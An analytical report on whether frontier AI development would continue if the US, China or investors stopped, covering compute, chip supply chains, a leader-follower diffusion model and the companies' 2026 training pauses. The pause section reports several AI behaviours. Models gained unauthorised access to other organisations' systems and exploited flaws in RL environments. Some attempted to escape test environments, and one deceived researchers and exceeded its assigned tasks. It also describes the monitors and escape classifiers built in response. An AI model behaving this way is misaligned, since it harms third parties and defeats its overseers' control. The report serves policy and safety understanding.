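# Would AI development continue if the major powers stopped, and could an AI system keep improving without outside investment?

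## What frontier AI progress runs on and who supplies it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The United States and China do most of that work. Of the 95 notable models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted for 2025, American institutions helped build 50, Chinese institutions 30, and South Korean institutions 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies built more than 90% of the 95 models.

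The United States and China compete on frontier AI and have no joint programme that either could leave, so coordination between them would mean agreeing to stop. They share a supply chain for chips that neither fully owns. Whether progress would continue without one or both countries, or without investors' money, depends on what resources the work requires and who could withhold them.

### The inputs

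Compute is the easiest input to count and to block. It is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and it requires chips, data centres and electricity. The same chips can often do both training, which builds or changes a model, and inference, which runs a finished one.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A stock of chips is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. This ignores memory and software, which greatly affect what a chip can do in practice, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally able to train a model.

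Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity was 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That total is probably low, because Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total nearer 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

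Better methods also count. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, and the usual way to combine it with hardware is a simple product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute grows through both more chips and more efficient methods, so freezing one slows growth a great deal but does not end it. Suppose a developer's training compute rises from 100 units this year to 250 next year, while its researchers find methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The 250 units can then do what 750 would have done with this year's methods, a 7.5-fold increase in effective compute. If the developer had stayed at 100 units, effective compute would still have tripled. Over two such years, it would grow about 56-fold with new chips and 9-fold without them. The 2.5-fold increase in training compute resembles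 the real growth in chip sales, but the threefold efficiency gain is made up for the example.

The product is only a way of accounting for progress, and it can mislead as a forecast because it treats the two factors as independent. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps with the United States in talent, model capability and applications all stem from its shortage of compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which relays his remarks, explains the link to talent. A laboratory with few chips runs few experiments and so trains few researchers of its own, and good researchers leave for places with more chips. But the shortage has also pushed Chinese laboratories to work hard on efficiency.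 One of the main uncertainties in this subject is how much algorithmic progress would slow if the supply of chips froze.

Effective compute also measures a model's inputs rather than its capability. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Governments have much less control over researchers and data. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. One set of projections from Epoch AI shows developers running out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, helps in the later stages of training but has not replaced human text in the first and largest stage. Careful data selection also helps. Olmo 3.1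 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One of those benchmarks is a high-school mathematics competition, so the results do not show that the two models are equal overall, but they do suggest that a shortage of text would slow progress rather than stop it.

The money that pays for everything else can come from outside investment, meaning funds from investors, lenders or governments, or from the revenue a company earns by selling AI services.

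### How many chips a large training run needs

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No large run keeps its chips busy all the time, and 40% of the theoretical rate is a reasonable assumption: Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s at 40.42% utilisation, according to Rogers, in *US export controls boost innovation in China*. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. One chip therefore does

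10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

in that time, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Everything scales in proportion. Half the chips take twice as long, and a run ten times larger needs 290,000 chips or a thousand days.

The run's 29,000 chips are only about 1/590 of the world capacity counted by Stanford HAI, but they would draw something like 50 megawatts for more than three months. This estimate uses Stanford HAI's figure of 29.6 gigawatts for the power capacity of all AI data centres, which works out at about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. The chips also need fast connections to one another, so analysts who estimate a country's capacity for frontier training count only large clusters, not scattered machines.

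The calculation covers only one successful training run. It leaves out the failed attempts and smaller experiments that come before that run, and the chips that serve the finished model to customers. A frontier developer therefore needs well over the calculated amount.

### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The methods differ, so the two Chinese figures don't show a fall from 15% to 10%. A yearly breakdown from Epoch AI, relayed in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, is better evidence of the trend. It puts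 the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 72% above describes a different set of chips, since Oracle, for instance, has a site in Indonesia, and many chips in the United States belong to companies outside the five. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

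AI developers often rent their compute rather than own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Chinese developers also rent, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that compute rented abroad makes up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and about a third of its supply in clusters large enough for frontier training. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and nearly all the compute at those sites is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

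These distinctions determine which chips a government could shut down or control. It can shut down chips on its own soil and give its own companies orders about chips they own elsewhere. Chips that a foreign company rents in a third country are harder to reach, and the US has only just tried to control them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on 760 H100s, so the limit is strict on paper. But the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce the rule.

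### The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and the world relies on a handful of companies for most of them. The table combines accounts from Stanford HAI, Goujon and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments best placed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US); Huawei (China) | United States |
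| Lithography and other chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), KLA (US) | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | South Korea |
| Packaging processor and memory together | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan |
| Refined minerals and magnets | Chinese refiners | China |

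American control is most direct in chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's account for most of the rest. However, a design provides no compute until someone can manufacture the chip.

Printing a chip requires lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that do this for the most advanced chips. It does not ship them to China but still sells some older models there, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, which cites CNBC. Cutting off sales of machines works slowly because factories can keep running the ones they have. Those machines need spare parts and engineers, however, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in August 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to withhold both from Chinese factories. Goujon and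 colleagues expect that the machines would degrade and eventually fail without this servicing.

TSMC then fabricates the processor. It makes almost every leading AI chip, mainly for American designers, and although its American expansion began operating in 2025, most of the work remains in Taiwan. If a war or a decision in Taipei stopped production there, the United States would lose most of its new supply. Washington has leverage over this step too, but it is more selective, because it can forbid TSMC to serve particular customers. The November rule also closed a self-certification route by which foundries had cleared advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Lawfare argues that such restrictions could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the long-held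 idea that its factories deter an attack because China would lose its chips as well. The more Washington cuts China off from those chips, the less China has to lose.

A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of this market and Micron holds the rest. South Korea could stop most of the world's production of AI chips by withholding HBM, though it is seldom mentioned in discussions of an AI race between two powers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, but new US export controls then nearly closed that market. By the second half of 2025, the four large American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply, and Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. The previous bottleneck was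 packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon.

China also has leverage because it supplies materials that the rest of the supply chain depends on. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials and produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cable that data centres need in enormous quantities. Chipmaking machines also use its rare-earth magnets. In October 2025 Beijing announced that it would require licences for magnets made anywhere in the world if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the measure for a year as part of a trade truce. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce such a rule at scale but think selective enforcement might be enough of a threat. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open.

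Each side supplies its own electricity, and here China has the advantage. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 China could power more AI data centres than the United States and its main partners combined. Even with its less efficient chips, China would have enough electricity to match American computing power, but it lacks the chips to do so.

The same group scores each country's market share in each layer of the industry from 0 to 4. In semiconductors, the United States gets 0.7, China gets 0.6, and America's partners together get 2.5. The index leaves out a lot of detail, and it doesn't measure how much harm a country could do by withdrawing. Still, it shows that the United States' strength in chips comes mainly from its allies, who hold much more of the market than it does. Epoch AI estimates that China is currently 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

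### Rivalry

China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how the government is pursuing that goal, including through an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and a national network to pool computing resources. RAND found Beijing more interested in industrial applications than in a race to general intelligence, though the founders of some Chinese laboratories say general intelligence is their goal. In the United States, private companies supply most of the money, while the government imposes export controls.

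Rivals also learn from each other. Methods and results spread from the leading developer to those behind it, a process called diffusion. Its channels include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. China has stayed this close partly through its own work and partly by having a leader to follow, but it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes.

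### What "stop" can mean

People who propose or predict a stop often mean different things by it.

The mildest version is a ban on new large training runs, for example on any run above 10^26 FLOP. Existing models stay in service, and small experiments and algorithmic progress continue. More efficient methods let developers do more within the limit. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what once took 3 × 10^26. A fixed limit therefore restricts developers less each year unless someone lowers it. The ban is attractive because verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, involves looking for something large.

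Ending capability research would go much further, because it would also halt the search for better methods. This appeals to people who want to prevent superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. (The US government also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) But an end to research is harder to check, because a few hundred chips running experiments look much like a few hundred chips doing anything else.

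If the supply of new chips stopped, research and training could continue on the existing stock. Developers would still lose a lot of computing power compared with continued growth, because most of the stock is always recent. In Stanford HAI's series, world capacity rose from 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million a year later, so a freeze at the start of 2025 would have left the world with about 60% less capacity than it had by December. But the largest training run could keep growing for some time, because developers could move chips over from inference. If Google could somehow link all of its 5 million H100-equivalents and stop serving its customers, it could perform about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a hundred days, 170 times the run in the example above. A fixed stock of chips is also the setting for software-only self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI methods.

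Any of these halts binds only the countries that accept it. Among countries that have not joined an agreement to restrain AI development (non-signatories), the most likely to matter are the middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with substantial AI talent, money or computing power.

Investors and lenders could stop funding AI development without any government ordering it or any company agreeing to it. Companies would still have the chips they had already paid for and revenue from customers, so the effect would depend heavily on who owns hardware and who rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have cloud bills to pay, would probably feel the shortage well before Google did.

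## When one company pauses: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI stopped again in September. No government ordered these pauses, and both companies kept their chips, staff and funding. The pauses are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a leading developer stops, though a fairly mild one.

Security incidents prompted the summer pauses. In July both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

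### OpenAI's August pause

The summer halts mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The model practises in environments, artificial settings that each have a task and a scoring method. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, a problem known as reward hacking. Both companies blamed their RL environments for part of the trouble, according to Fortune (2026).

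OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and held back its largest planned RL run for longer, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that other research and work on customer products also continued.

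OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

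The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), though on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to that date, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

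The safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and testing that involves tools for its stronger models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, its chips would do about a sixth less useful work. A developer whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year would need about ten weeks of growth to make that up. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas a two-week halt delays work by at most two weeks.

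The two-week pause may have delayed OpenAI by less than two weeks, because staff can repair environments and plan experiments while a run waits, which leaves less to do afterward. Whether OpenAI lost the full two weeks depends on whether RL was the step holding everything else up. The company says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that the interruption had a real effect.

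### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic paused less of its work than OpenAI did. For several weeks, it paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models and the cybersecurity tests that outside organisations ran on those models. It also briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. During the halt, it built a classifier to automatically detect a model trying to escape its test environment. By 31 August most RL was running again, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others were waiting for a newer version of the classifier.

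The company had arguably interrupted its own work more in the spring, before any of the July incidents. Its staff were producing RL environments faster than its reviewers could check them, so in April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used in production. It found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training work, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

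One of Anthropic's experiments helps explain why it paused particular environments instead of all RL. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. If flawed environments cause much of the bad behaviour, a developer can remove them and continue training on the rest. But Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause, and in the simulations another AI model supplied the results of every action.

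Neither company came close to a full stop. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, describes the companies as stopping the parts of their process that they could not trust, whereas campaigners want a much broader and longer halt. That seems right, so the summer pauses provide little evidence of what a company would lose by ending capability research altogether.

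### OpenAI's September pause and the model it withheld

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, about three weeks later, and an agreement between rivals could hardly rely on such late reporting.

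During those 11 days, OpenAI kept some of its computers running and set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. The agents found ways out of it, including flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported them.

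Training resumed with one lasting restriction. OpenAI's frontier models now train without access to the live internet, and agents that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says training and most testing don't need the live internet, and it plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve. If the company is right, the restriction should reduce capability only slightly.

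In the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished model it had planned to launch in October. It had expected a large improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's own explanation was milder. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

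This result was awkward because OpenAI had just praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope. In tests modelled on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to compromise the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when run without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra had never tried. The improvement evidently did not carry over to the next model automatically. A developer that pauses to fix one model may have to pause again for its successor.

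OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it withdrew the earlier model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI commercially more than the 11-day pause did, since it moved the company's next flagship from October to the second half of November. It did less to slow research, because a company that withholds a model still has the model and what its staff learned by building it.

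As of December 2026, OpenAI is training frontier models again and has replaced the one it cancelled. Anthropic has also moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Companies kept releasing new models during the pauses, including the companies that were pausing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it described its halt. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week its September pause began. These releases are weak evidence that training continued, because a company finishes training a model well before releasing it. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* makes this point about Fable 5.1, which had probably finished training some time earlier and spent the last few weeks in pre-release checks. Any effect of an August pause would show up in models released in the autumn.

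By then OpenAI had lost ground. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and launched at a lower price. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index at its release, between Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

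OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may well have helped its rivals overtake it, since Google and Anthropic were competing for those weeks against a model that OpenAI had meant to replace. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training, and it still finished first. The leading developers were also close enough that the lead could have changed without any pause.

The cost of running a capable model kept falling as well. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, scored 57 on the index, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. OpenAI had cut the cost of that level of performance by more than 80% in less than eleven weeks, a period that included the September pause.

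Even a complete halt of two weeks would be hard to see in figures like these. In the previous section's example, a developer's effective compute grew 7.5-fold in a year. Two weeks of growth at that rate is about 8%, which is small compared with the differences between releases. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on Astra's safety documentation, takes most of GPT-6.1's training to have lasted only about a week, and argues that short pauses will not mean much if a company can produce a new generation that fast. The week may understate the work involved, since a training run depends on months of earlier research and on environments that staff have built. But if training runs are now so short, a pause would have to interrupt that earlier research to have much effect.

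The events of 2026 support only the limited conclusion that when one leading company stops part of its training for a few weeks, the others carry on and customers barely notice. We can't infer from them how far closing OpenAI for a year would set back the frontier. In that case, its chips would presumably go to other tenants and many of its researchers to other laboratories, and neither happened in 2026.

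### Why the companies want to slow down together

Both companies say they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories fear that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, particularly once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They ask the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" that kind of development. The letter does not define how this would work, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

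Anthropic says a single company can put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and it counts its summer pause as an example. But it says preventing a race in which everyone cuts corners takes coordination between governments and industry, and it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. The word "lawful" probably matters, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products can break competition law. OpenAI's chief scientist has also written in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed.

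In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that, in reasoning Axios quotes in part, a developer that pauses alone for safety falls behind, and companies that take fewer precautions then lead the field and build equally capable AI.

This argument holds only if rivals are close behind and really are less careful. The first condition is plainly met, given how quickly the top place changed hands in the autumn. The second is harder to judge, and a company has an obvious interest in believing it about its competitors. The pause must also last long enough for a rival to take the lead. OpenAI's two-week pause set it back little, so the argument gives no strong reason to avoid short pauses, and the companies' own behaviour suggests that they agree. The argument is much stronger against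 a year-long pause.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the August pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means that laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and it does not require a delay of fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raises the worry that market pressure will help decide how much time is enough. So far investors do not seem to have punished either company. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. But with that much money at stake, both also have more to lose from a long stop.

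The Trump administration has shown little interest in a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, shortly before planned talks with China on AI. Anthropic's argument about companies is the same one Bessent makes about countries. The Center for American Progress sees some hope in it, since the objection would no longer hold if China agreed to pause.

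Washington has nevertheless slowed individual American companies. Its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use the models, but the companies could still train new ones. They also did not apply to Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July.

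## If the United States or China stopped alone

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and its American rivals carried on. If every American developer stopped while China continued, the best models would stay about as good as they were until Chinese developers caught up. Progress would then continue as fast as China could manage with nobody ahead of it. How long catching up took, and how fast progress was afterwards, would depend on how much of China's progress comes from its own research rather than from following American companies.

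### A follower and a halted leader

The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models this situation with a leader and a follower. His main purpose is to find out how long a pause by both countries could hold, but he begins with a leader that stops alone. The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

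Own research speeds up as the follower gets more chips and as its models get better at helping with research. The rest of the progress is diffusion, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Written out in full, with F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's, the equation is

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

Here a_B sets the follower's initial research speed, e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as chips accumulate, and φ(F_B)/φ(0) measures how much research speeds up as models improve. The "max" switches diffusion off once the follower catches up, since it then has nobody to learn from.

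In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At its initial speed it would need only about six, but it slows down as the gap shrinks because diffusion closes a fraction of the remaining gap.

A simpler version of the model, in which own research runs at a constant speed, makes this easy to follow. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower starts out closing 16.7 points a month, of which 3.4 come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. After six months the gap is down to 31 points. Diffusion now adds only about 4 points a month, so the follower's total speed has fallen by more than half, and the last 31 points take another six months. The general formula is

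catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. In this example u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much sooner. Gan estimates it would take 4.4 months if the follower still starts six months behind. It takes less than six months because Gan's model assumes compute keeps growing, so the follower repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

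The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. The 81% therefore follows from the 12 months and can't be used as evidence for it. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, an eight-month lag would lower diffusion's share to 58%, and a four-month lag would raise it to 94%. The model also describes a future period that begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, and Gan treats the leader and follower as generic countries. Still, the model gives a good reason to think that a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests, if its follower depends heavily on diffusion.

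Gan's example also suggests that the frontier would move slowly after the follower caught up. When the two are equally capable, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, so progress would continue at roughly that pace if the leader never resumed.

Because the follower's own research is slow, a leader has much more room to slow down than to halt. The leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could without diffusion. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on research, so a leader can reach 13% of its full speed with less than 2% of its usual research compute. It could cut the share of its chips doing capability research from 50% to 0.86% without being overtaken, but its lead would shrink, leaving less room for a full halt later. At a share of 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

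### China as the follower

China is much closer to Gan's 12-month follower than to his 4.4-month one, because it has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power on paper. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the real difference is probably larger.

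Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger centre's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion, and projects a capacity of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. By the arithmetic in the first section, 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly four times what Epoch AI tentatively estimates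 OpenAI used to train GPT-5 in 2025. China could therefore continue to train large models on Huawei's chips, though not on the scale of the newest American ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors.

The chips that China gets from abroad make it harder to predict its position if the United States stopped alone. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers supplied about a third of China's compute, or more than half at the top of its range. It combines an estimate of the chips that leave legitimate supply chains with an estimate of the chips that dealers resell in China. Indictments and news reports describe the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The rest of the estimate depends on how much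 smuggling goes undetected.

If the United States stopped developing AI, Nvidia might still be free to make chips, but it would have lost many of its biggest customers. Some of those chips would probably reach China unless the US government strictly enforced its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling chips freely during an American halt would therefore help China catch up.

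The square-root rule gives a rough check on Gan's figure of 12 months. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, and the square root of a seventh is about 0.38. If China's chips and researchers were as productive as American ones, its own research should run at about 38% of the American speed, nearly three times the 13% in Gan's example. If the lag is still six months and diffusion supplies the rest of China's current speed, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 8 months. Less efficient chips would lengthen it, so a range of 8 to 12 months is reasonable if the rest of the model is right.

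Money would also hold China back at first. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Salaries are lower in China, where AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year according to Fortune (2026), but smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price. An American halt would gradually ease this shortage. Once Chinese models were better than the frozen American ones, customers would have a reason to switch, and their payments could fund more chips.

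### How far behind China is, and what it copies

Gan's six-month lag is close to the best measurements. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

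Other reports suggest a much closer race. Bloomberg Intelligence said in October that Chinese models trailed by 3%, a record low, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But a model can be many months behind and still score almost as well, because the best models tend to have similar scores near the top of a test. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Rankings also depend on who released a model most recently. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

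By late November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on that index while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although recent changes to the tests explain part of the difference. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because Chinese companies can rent fewer chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to distil. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because of the chip shortage.

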